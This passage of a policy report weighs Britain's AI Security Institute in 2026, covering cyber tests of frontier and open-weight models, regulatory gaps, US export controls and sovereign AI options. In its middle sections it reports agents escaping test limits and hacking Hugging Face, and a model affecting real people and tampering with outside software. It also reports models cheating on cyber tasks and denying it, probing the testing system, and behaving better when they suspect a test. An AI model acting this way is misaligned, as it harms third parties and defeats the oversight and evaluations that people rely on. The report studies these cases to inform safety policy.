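| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

The size of the lag depends on the measure. Kimi K3 completes about as many steps on average as Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. Measured by the first complete takeover, it was only three months behind Mythos Preview. But on a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, whereas the best models did about 20 times.

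A success rate of one in ten is more alarming than it sounds because attempts are cheap to repeat. If attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On a real network, however, a failed attempt could alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

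AISI regards the lag as time in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. Measuring the lag is therefore useful only if organisations act on the result. A hospital that takes a year to replace old software gains little from knowing it has four months. Money for security upgrades complements AISI's work, and Lawrence's worry about spreading expertise applies here too.

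### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), its chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, asked the government what the incident meant for Britain's safety arrangements and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

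AISI had a similar incident in its own tests that month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explained that AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI models were also involved. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 tried to tamper with software maintained by someone unconnected to the test. AISI said that nobody was harmed but still considered the incident serious.

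Researchers at AISI then recreated the test in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

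The incidents are good evidence that someone needs to study how these systems behave when they work unsupervised. They are also evidence that testing can be dangerous. AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, as it normally did for cyber tests at the time, and the model was running without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default and has tightened its monitoring.

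The Hugging Face attack came from a company's own testing, which would have gone ahead whatever Britain did. This weakens the argument a critic might make that Britain would have been safer without AISI that month. AISI also published an account of its own incident within about a week and examined the causes in public, which no law requires a company to do. The stronger lesson is that a state needs enough engineers and secure computers to test dangerous systems properly, since a cheap testing programme may be worse than none.

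### What the tests cannot do

AISI needs developers' permission to test a closed model before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee found in 2024 that some had not given it, despite an agreement at the 2023 summit. Wired-Gov reports that Greg Clark, then the committee's chair, wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models. Access seems to have improved, since AISI now advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants. But a developer can still withdraw access, perhaps just when AISI's tests have found something embarrassing.

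AISI also cannot stop a release. It and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting attacks, but they could only warn people. When they published their results, Moonshot planned to release the weights within four days.

Test results are becoming harder to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in one study by the AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it. A model that cheats may appear better at hacking than it is. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitoring may have missed some cases. In one case, AISI staff had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model tried to get into the testing system, setting off an alarm but doing no damage.

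Models also increasingly treat situations as tests. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal signals during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a significant choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic had not estimated how treating situations as tests changed the model's behaviour.

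The effect could be substantial. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 2 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43 per cent of cases, testers will see misbehaviour 6.6 per cent of the time, about a third less than in real use. This is a bigger problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do. A model that takes over a network has shown that it can, whatever it believed, so tests of ability are misleading only if the model deliberately does badly.

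AISI's tests also become too easy as models improve. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of AISI's short tasks on every attempt, so those tasks could not measure how much more it could do. AISI is now building test networks with active defences. A country that stops investing in such tests will soon be able to measure only whether new models match earlier ones.

### Ten gaps and the argument over a law

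On 13 October 2026 MPs questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials followed, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later the committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Most of the gaps clearly need a law to close them, though the committee did not sort them by whether they need money or legislation.

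| Gap | Could a larger AISI close it without a new law? |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | No. AISI can advise, but ministers and Parliament must decide |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | No |
| No independent verification of companies' safety claims | Partly, where developers agree |
| Too few controls on training, containment and use inside companies before release | No |
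| No proof of safety before release | Partly, where developers agree |
| No duty to report incidents | No |
| No power to restrict or halt a model's deployment | No |
| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Partly, through research on safer methods |
| Inadequate liability and compensation | No |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | No |

The extra £120 million that AISI received in October could therefore help with about three of the ten. The other seven would cost the state little, although some would cost developers money. A duty to report incidents, for example, would not take researchers from universities or chips from Isambard-AI. On this evidence, Britain could make its safety policy much stronger without losing much more public research capacity.

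The committee recommended combining several approaches, including specific rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention. It also stressed that AISI is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) had called for a single AI regulator with the power to enforce the law.

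One argument for separating the regulator from AISI is that developers may speak more openly to scientists who cannot fine them. Another is that scientists may hesitate to punish developers they rely on for access. But a regulator would also need technical staff, and would recruit from the same small group of experts. Britain could limit this competition for staff by having AISI do the tests and the regulator act on the results.

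*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, takes a broader view of harm than AISI does. It concentrates on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain compensation, and it describes the law as patchy, with no single body coordinating the regulators. An AI bill that dealt only with frontier models would not address these complaints, while one that tried to deal with everything might take years. Hogarth's sequencing problem with staff therefore applies to legislation too.

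In June 2026 a peer told the Lords that the government was legislating on cyber security across the economy but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety, for fear of impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Onwurah's letter in September raised a separate concern about independence. Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Voluntary arrangements depend heavily on trust, which such overlaps weaken.

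AISI wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November, and the government published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. The prime minister read parts of it to MPs, according to Byrne's transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). AISI said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

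Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks from organisations in November than in the previous six months combined. Attacks probably increased, but reports may also have risen partly because victims became quicker to recognise the use of AI or more willing to report it.

In response, Burnham proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. Three of these overlap with the gaps the committee identified, and Byrne, its chair, welcomed the overlap. But the principles have no legal force. Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" that Britain would lead during its G20 presidency in 2027, and chose to seek international agreement before introducing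 a British AI bill.

One good reason for this order is that most leading developers are American or Chinese, so a British law could not easily control how they train their models. Another is that strict rules in one country might delay releases there. Burnham said some leading developers had privately told the government that intervention was needed, which suggests an agreement is at least possible.

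However, Britain does not need other countries' consent to protect whistleblowers or to require companies operating in Britain to report incidents there. If AI continued to improve at the rate AISI estimated in February, the cyber tasks it can complete would become almost six times as long during 2027. Urgency justified founding AISI before there was an international agreement, and it equally justifies passing these simpler laws before there is one. If the government accepts the warning in AISI's letter, its G20 timetable is not a good enough reason to delay them.

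### Could innovation policy have done the same?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted Britain to build its safety expertise on a thriving commercial and academic sector. One test of this idea is whether Britain could have put AISI's money into research and companies and still had people able to evaluate Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Much of the necessary skill exists outside government. Carnegie Mellon University developed the test of Chrome's software that AISI and CAISI used on Kimi K3. METR, a non-profit research group, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Its results imply that this length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is close to AISI's estimate for cyber tasks. AISI also recruited senior staff from companies and universities. If Britain had spent the money on academic research, it would probably have some good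 public tests today.

The example of Hogarth's lone researcher suggests that this would not have been enough. British governments had funded AI research for years, yet the department in charge had almost nobody who could test a frontier model. This evidence is not conclusive, because the department was only a few months old and the intelligence agencies had their own experts. But a research grant does not give ministers an expert to consult when a developer announces a dangerous model. Researchers funded by a grant also do not normally get a copy of that model with its safeguards switched off, or secret information about which attacks a hostile state is planning.

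A more ambitious innovation policy might have produced a British frontier developer. At the hearing with Hogarth, Ben Brooks of Stability AI said that France had recently put €40 million into open-source development and €500 million into wider innovation in language models. Such a company would employ people who can test models, but it would be testing its own models and would have a commercial interest in the results. Its American rivals would also have little reason to let it examine their unreleased models.

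The United States has far more AI companies and researchers than Britain. President Trump's administration put growth ahead of safety but still kept a state testing body, which worked with AISI on Kimi K3. If private expertise could replace state testing anywhere, it would be in the United States. A government can therefore want security evaluation without accepting everything that critics mean by a safety focus, and Britain would probably have needed something like AISI even under the most successful innovation policy.

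### Did 2026 refute the 2024 forecast?

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought an AI catastrophe was possible but not likely within three years. The incidents at AISI and Hugging Face were far below its threshold of more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage, so they do not refute the forecast, which still has two months to run.

Three years without a catastrophe do little to confirm the forecast either. Suppose one forecaster had put the probability of a catastrophe in that period at 5 per cent and another at 30 per cent. Someone who initially trusted both equally should now put only 58 per cent of their trust in the first. Testing and better safeguards may also have prevented a catastrophe, in which case the forecast came true partly because of the work that the committee thought had received too much attention.

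The events of 2026 are better evidence about the committee's reasoning than about its conclusion. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the committee expected the most immediate dangers to come from AI making existing crimes easier and cheaper. The increase in reported cyberattacks fits this well. But the committee also listed destructive cyber tools among the possible causes of a catastrophe, and models can now carry out a simulated attack that would take an expert 20 hours. A forecast for the next three years should therefore be less reassuring than the one for the last three.

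The forecast could also have been correct without supporting the committee's view that the government had gone too far. A catastrophe that is "not likely" could still have a 10 per cent chance of happening over three years, or about 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, if each catastrophe caused £20 billion of damage, AISI would cover its cost by preventing about one in eleven.

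## Influence and access for a country that does not build frontier models

The Lords committee feared that if Britain's AI sector fell behind, the country would come to depend on a few overseas technology firms and lose its influence over AI safety. Britain has no frontier model of its own, so the events of 2026 test that fear. They also show that a dependent country can lose access, a voice and continuity. Access means British testers and customers can use the newest models. A voice means other governments and developers take British views into account when they make rules. Continuity means hospitals, banks and the armed forces can carry on if a supplier cuts them off.

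### The American order of June 2026

At the start of June 2026 President Trump signed an order allowing the US government to vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary for developers, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The government took much stronger action ten days later.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive covering two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had just released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5, a version without some of those safeguards, was for selected cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.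 Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. The company replied that this had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also asked the government to drop the restriction, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

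Britain received no special treatment. Sir Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had officials lobby the White House over the weekend, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. The EU lobbied too, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reported that European and American officials had discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but that Washington had made no commitment. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the ban also covered cyber defenders in partner countries. AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but neither Anthropic's statement nor the news reports mention an exception for AISI.

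The restriction lasted 18 days and ended in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). On 30 June it told the company that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed export licences, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had by then agreed to further steps against misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities.

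None of these accounts credits British lobbying with the outcome. Pressure inside the United States probably mattered more, because American customers had lost access to the models too. If Anthropic develops a way to check its users' nationality, a future order could exempt Americans and might therefore last longer.

The immediate damage in Britain was probably modest. The Next Web wrote that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work, but the model had been public for less than a week, so few can have depended on it heavily, and most could go back to an older one. A bigger concern is that a second American supplier might not have helped. In the same fortnight, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 model at the Trump administration's request. Contracts with both companies give a hospital some protection if one fails, but much less if Washington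 restricts foreigners' access to both.

Commercial strength did not protect other countries' access either. France has a language-model developer, Mistral, and Canada has Cohere, but French and Canadian users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, though they had a less capable domestic alternative. A country whose companies mainly build applications is in a weaker position, because the more of them rely on American models, the more damage a long interruption would do. The committee's warning about continuity is therefore right for countries that don't build models, but a thriving AI sector of the kind Britain mostly has would not remove the danger.

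A country can host a leading laboratory and still lose access to its models if the owner is foreign. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an order like the one in June, applied to Google's models, would have barred its British researchers from systems they had helped to build.

### What testing expertise has bought

AISI's early access has been valuable but irregular.

| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI's access |
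|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Tested it in the month of its announcement |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Helped to test its safeguards before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Tested it before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Reportedly none before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | The White House reportedly asked the developers to wait for an American review |

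The Financial Times reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model withheld from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did receive it (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Anthropic gave no public reason at the time. A possible reason emerged three weeks later. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with foreign partners until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

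The Trump administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's difficulties had lasted about six weeks. During that time it could still test models on general sale, but only after release, like any other customer. It could not buy access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to approved partners.

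The best evidence that expertise helps is a comparison with the EU. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks. Britain's AISI was already testing the model in July, as Järviniemi and colleagues' study of the incident shows. The EU has about 450 million people and a binding AI law, whereas Britain has a much smaller market and no such law. Size and legal powers evidently did not get ENISA access sooner, although the talks may have been slow for reasons unrelated to its expertise.

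In 2025 British ministers also signed memoranda of understanding on research with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these do not legally bind the companies. They are also less useful if the companies cannot decide for themselves who gets access to their models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI needed US government approval for the lists of partners who could use their strongest models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

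Commentators drew different lessons from the Mythos 5.1 report. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, wrote that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, thought governments should make independent testing compulsory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a worrying precedent and added that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI, its American counterpart.

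McBride was right that Britain's access now depends on American politics, but the reversal in October shows that those politics can also change in Britain's favour. A British testing law would not solve the problem alone, since a developer that Washington had told to wait would have to disobey one government or the other. Brundage's point suggests that AISI's skill would protect access better. If AISI can find dangers that American testers lack the staff to find, the United States has its own reasons to give it access. The two institutes were testing Kimi K3 together within weeks of the June order. This influence lasts only while AISI stays good at its job, so cutting its budget to fund companies could reduce Britain's access.

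Expertise has also brought attention from other governments. In April Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI after its evaluation of Mythos Preview, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as partners and promised to publish best practice on testing at the July meeting of a network of similar institutes, which first met in 2024 with ten members. She had a reason to overstate this interest, which is not yet influence. But a law that requires tests needs a testing method, and a country that supplies the method has some say in how the law works. Other institutes already use AISI's testing software.

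### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham wants to use this standing to secure an international agreement. In September the new prime minister presented Britain as an honest broker between countries (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover the principles he put to MPs on 30 November, including human control, incident reporting and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026; EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

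All of this remains a proposal. No government had signed the compact by early December, and the G20 cannot pass laws. It normally works by consensus, so one reluctant member can weaken or block a text. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a summary of a Politico report on the Greek news site Enikos, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable.

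Britain has managed something similar before. At the 2023 summit it persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU to sign a declaration on AI safety. It succeeded because it moved early on safety rather than because it had a large AI industry, although having Google DeepMind in London probably helped. This is evidence that a country can have influence without being commercially strong. But signing a general declaration commits a government to very little, and two summits later, in Paris in 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign. That refusal may make other countries doubt Britain when Burnham offers to be an honest broker.

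Incident reporting is the part of the compact most likely to succeed. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the US government has already accepted the principle. Britain could try to get governments to use the same definitions and share the reports. Independent checks would be harder to agree on because they require deciding who checks the models and what happens when one fails.

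If the United States or China refuses, Britain could go ahead with a "coalition of the willing", the phrase in Enikos' headline. The EU, Britain, Japan and Canada produce about a quarter of the world's output, so developers would be reluctant to lose their customers there. Those countries, having lost access to one model in June, would also be reluctant to give up the models.

### What British money has bought

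The British government wants commercial policy to provide the continuity that testing cannot, mainly through the Sovereign AI Unit, which has a fund of up to £500 million. Kendall described the aim as "reducing over-dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and ministers do not intend to make Britain self-sufficient. After the June order, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave defence as the most pressing example, because the armed forces now use the most capable models in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity.

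Ministers have therefore backed selected parts of the supply chain, including novel chips, computing time for start-ups and an autonomous defence company. This is sensible for a government that cannot afford everything. Britain would gain bargaining power if one of these companies made something that other countries could not easily replace. The Netherlands has such a company in ASML, whose machines every leading chipmaker needs. But the United States has pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's exports to China, so having a vital supplier can also expose a country to foreign pressure. None of the British investments mentioned so far would have replaced Fable 5 in June.

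Britain's £500 million fund, about $660 million, is too small for a serious attempt at the frontier. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The British fund would cover roughly two days of that spending. It would buy less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic, which investors valued at over $900 billion in 2026. Google spent almost $200 million on computing to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. If the cost of training a leading model has only doubled each year since, a single training run in 2026 would cost more than twice the whole fund.

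Testing frontier models is much cheaper than building them. AISI's planned £60 million a year is less than Anthropic pledged in April for its initiative to secure critical software, yet it gives Britain some access and influence. The Sovereign AI Fund may in time bring growth and resilience, but it has produced less so far. The comparison is a little unfair to the fund, because AISI has been working since 2023 and young companies usually take years to prove themselves.

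### A national language model after June

The June order revived the case for a sovereign language model, which ministers had rejected in 2024. Mishcon de Reya noted that British industry groups were developing domestic models, but that none available could match Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and that the gap would not close quickly. A domestic model could still keep essential work going without matching them, as long as it is good enough for that work and nobody abroad can switch it off.

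The Lords committee preferred to commission a model from an outside developer and run it on secure public machines. If Britain had done this with an American company, its copy could have kept running in June. Getting the copy might be harder. Export lawyers told Reuters that the June order had a weak legal basis because foreigners use AI models remotely and nobody physically exports them. Giving the British government a model's parameters would look much more like an export, so the US government could require a licence before delivery.

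An open-weight model avoids this problem, because Britain can download it in advance. AISI found that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a country that had to switch to those models could use AI for cyber tasks about 36 to 55 per cent as long as before. The loss would be serious for cyber defenders but tolerable for an office that uses AI to summarise documents.

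Dependence on Chinese models has its own dangers. The backdoor experiments run on Isambard-AI showed that a small amount of poisoned training data can corrupt a model. Before a hospital used a Chinese model, officials would want someone to check it for hidden flaws, though no test is guaranteed to find them. AISI's skills are useful for this work, and it needs no one's permission to study a model it can download, so safety expertise and sovereign capability complement each other here.

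A sensible reserve would therefore consist of a few open-weight models that AISI had examined, public computers with time set aside to run them, and regular drills in which essential services switched to them. This would cost far less than building a British frontier model, but it would depend on foreign companies continuing to release good open-weight models.

### Three strategies for a mid-sized country

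Politicians and analysts disagree about what a country of Britain's size should try to be good at.

| Strategy | Access | Voice | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the frontier race | Its own models, but no guarantee of others' | Probably strong if the attempt succeeds | Good, as long as it can buy chips |
| Specialise in using AI | The same as any customer | Weak, unless the market is large | Poor without a reserve |
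| Specialise in testing | Early, when the developer's government allows it | Some, through shared methods and advice | None directly, but it helps to check a reserve |

The June order is the best argument for trying to build frontier models. A country with its own frontier developer could have carried on almost as before, and other governments would want its agreement to any rules. But judging by Mistral, a mid-sized country can keep a model developer in business without reaching the frontier. Even if ten countries pooled their money, each contributing as much as Britain's fund, the total would cover only about 19 days of Stargate's planned spending. They would also still need advanced chips, mostly from the American company Nvidia, so the United States could restrict those instead.

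Specialising in adoption looks better on cost. OECD estimates cited by MPs imply that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and companies can earn most of this with models that someone else built. If an interruption like the one in June happened every year and wiped out the entire gain for 18 days, the loss would be about £1.9 billion, or 5 per cent of the annual gain. The real loss would probably be smaller because older models would keep working, unless the interruption hit something like a hospital's emergency systems. Temporary interruptions are therefore a poor reason to hold back from using AI. A permanent one would be much more serious, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had such systemic dangers in mind when he compared the June shutdown with the financial crisis of 2008.

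The case for testing rests on Britain's lead over other countries. In May, before the American restrictions, Parmy Olson argued in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (2026) that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. AISI's results support the claim about Britain's skill. But events in September showed the weakness of the strategy, because even a country that is very good at testing models may have to wait for someone else to provide them.

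Britain can combine these strategies. Adoption and testing together cost far less than a frontier developer. Each also partly makes up for the other's weakness, since companies that rely on AI need someone to check it, and a larger market gives developers more reason to cooperate. Neither protects Britain from an order like the one in June, so the reserve would have to do that.

Diplomacy could reduce the risk further. A 2026 paper from the University of Surrey recommended that Britain negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts, while investing in talent and in AI that a mid-sized country can afford. Such guarantees may be hard to obtain, since New Statesman (2026) reported that the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, meant to deepen cooperation on technology, was still on hold in June. Britain might have a better chance with a more modest request,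 such as asking the United States to give its allies 30 days' notice before cutting off a model already in use. With that promise in place, the June dispute would have ended before Britain lost anything. Washington would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and it considered June to be one, so British negotiators would need the notice period to apply even in emergencies, at least for AISI and hospitals.
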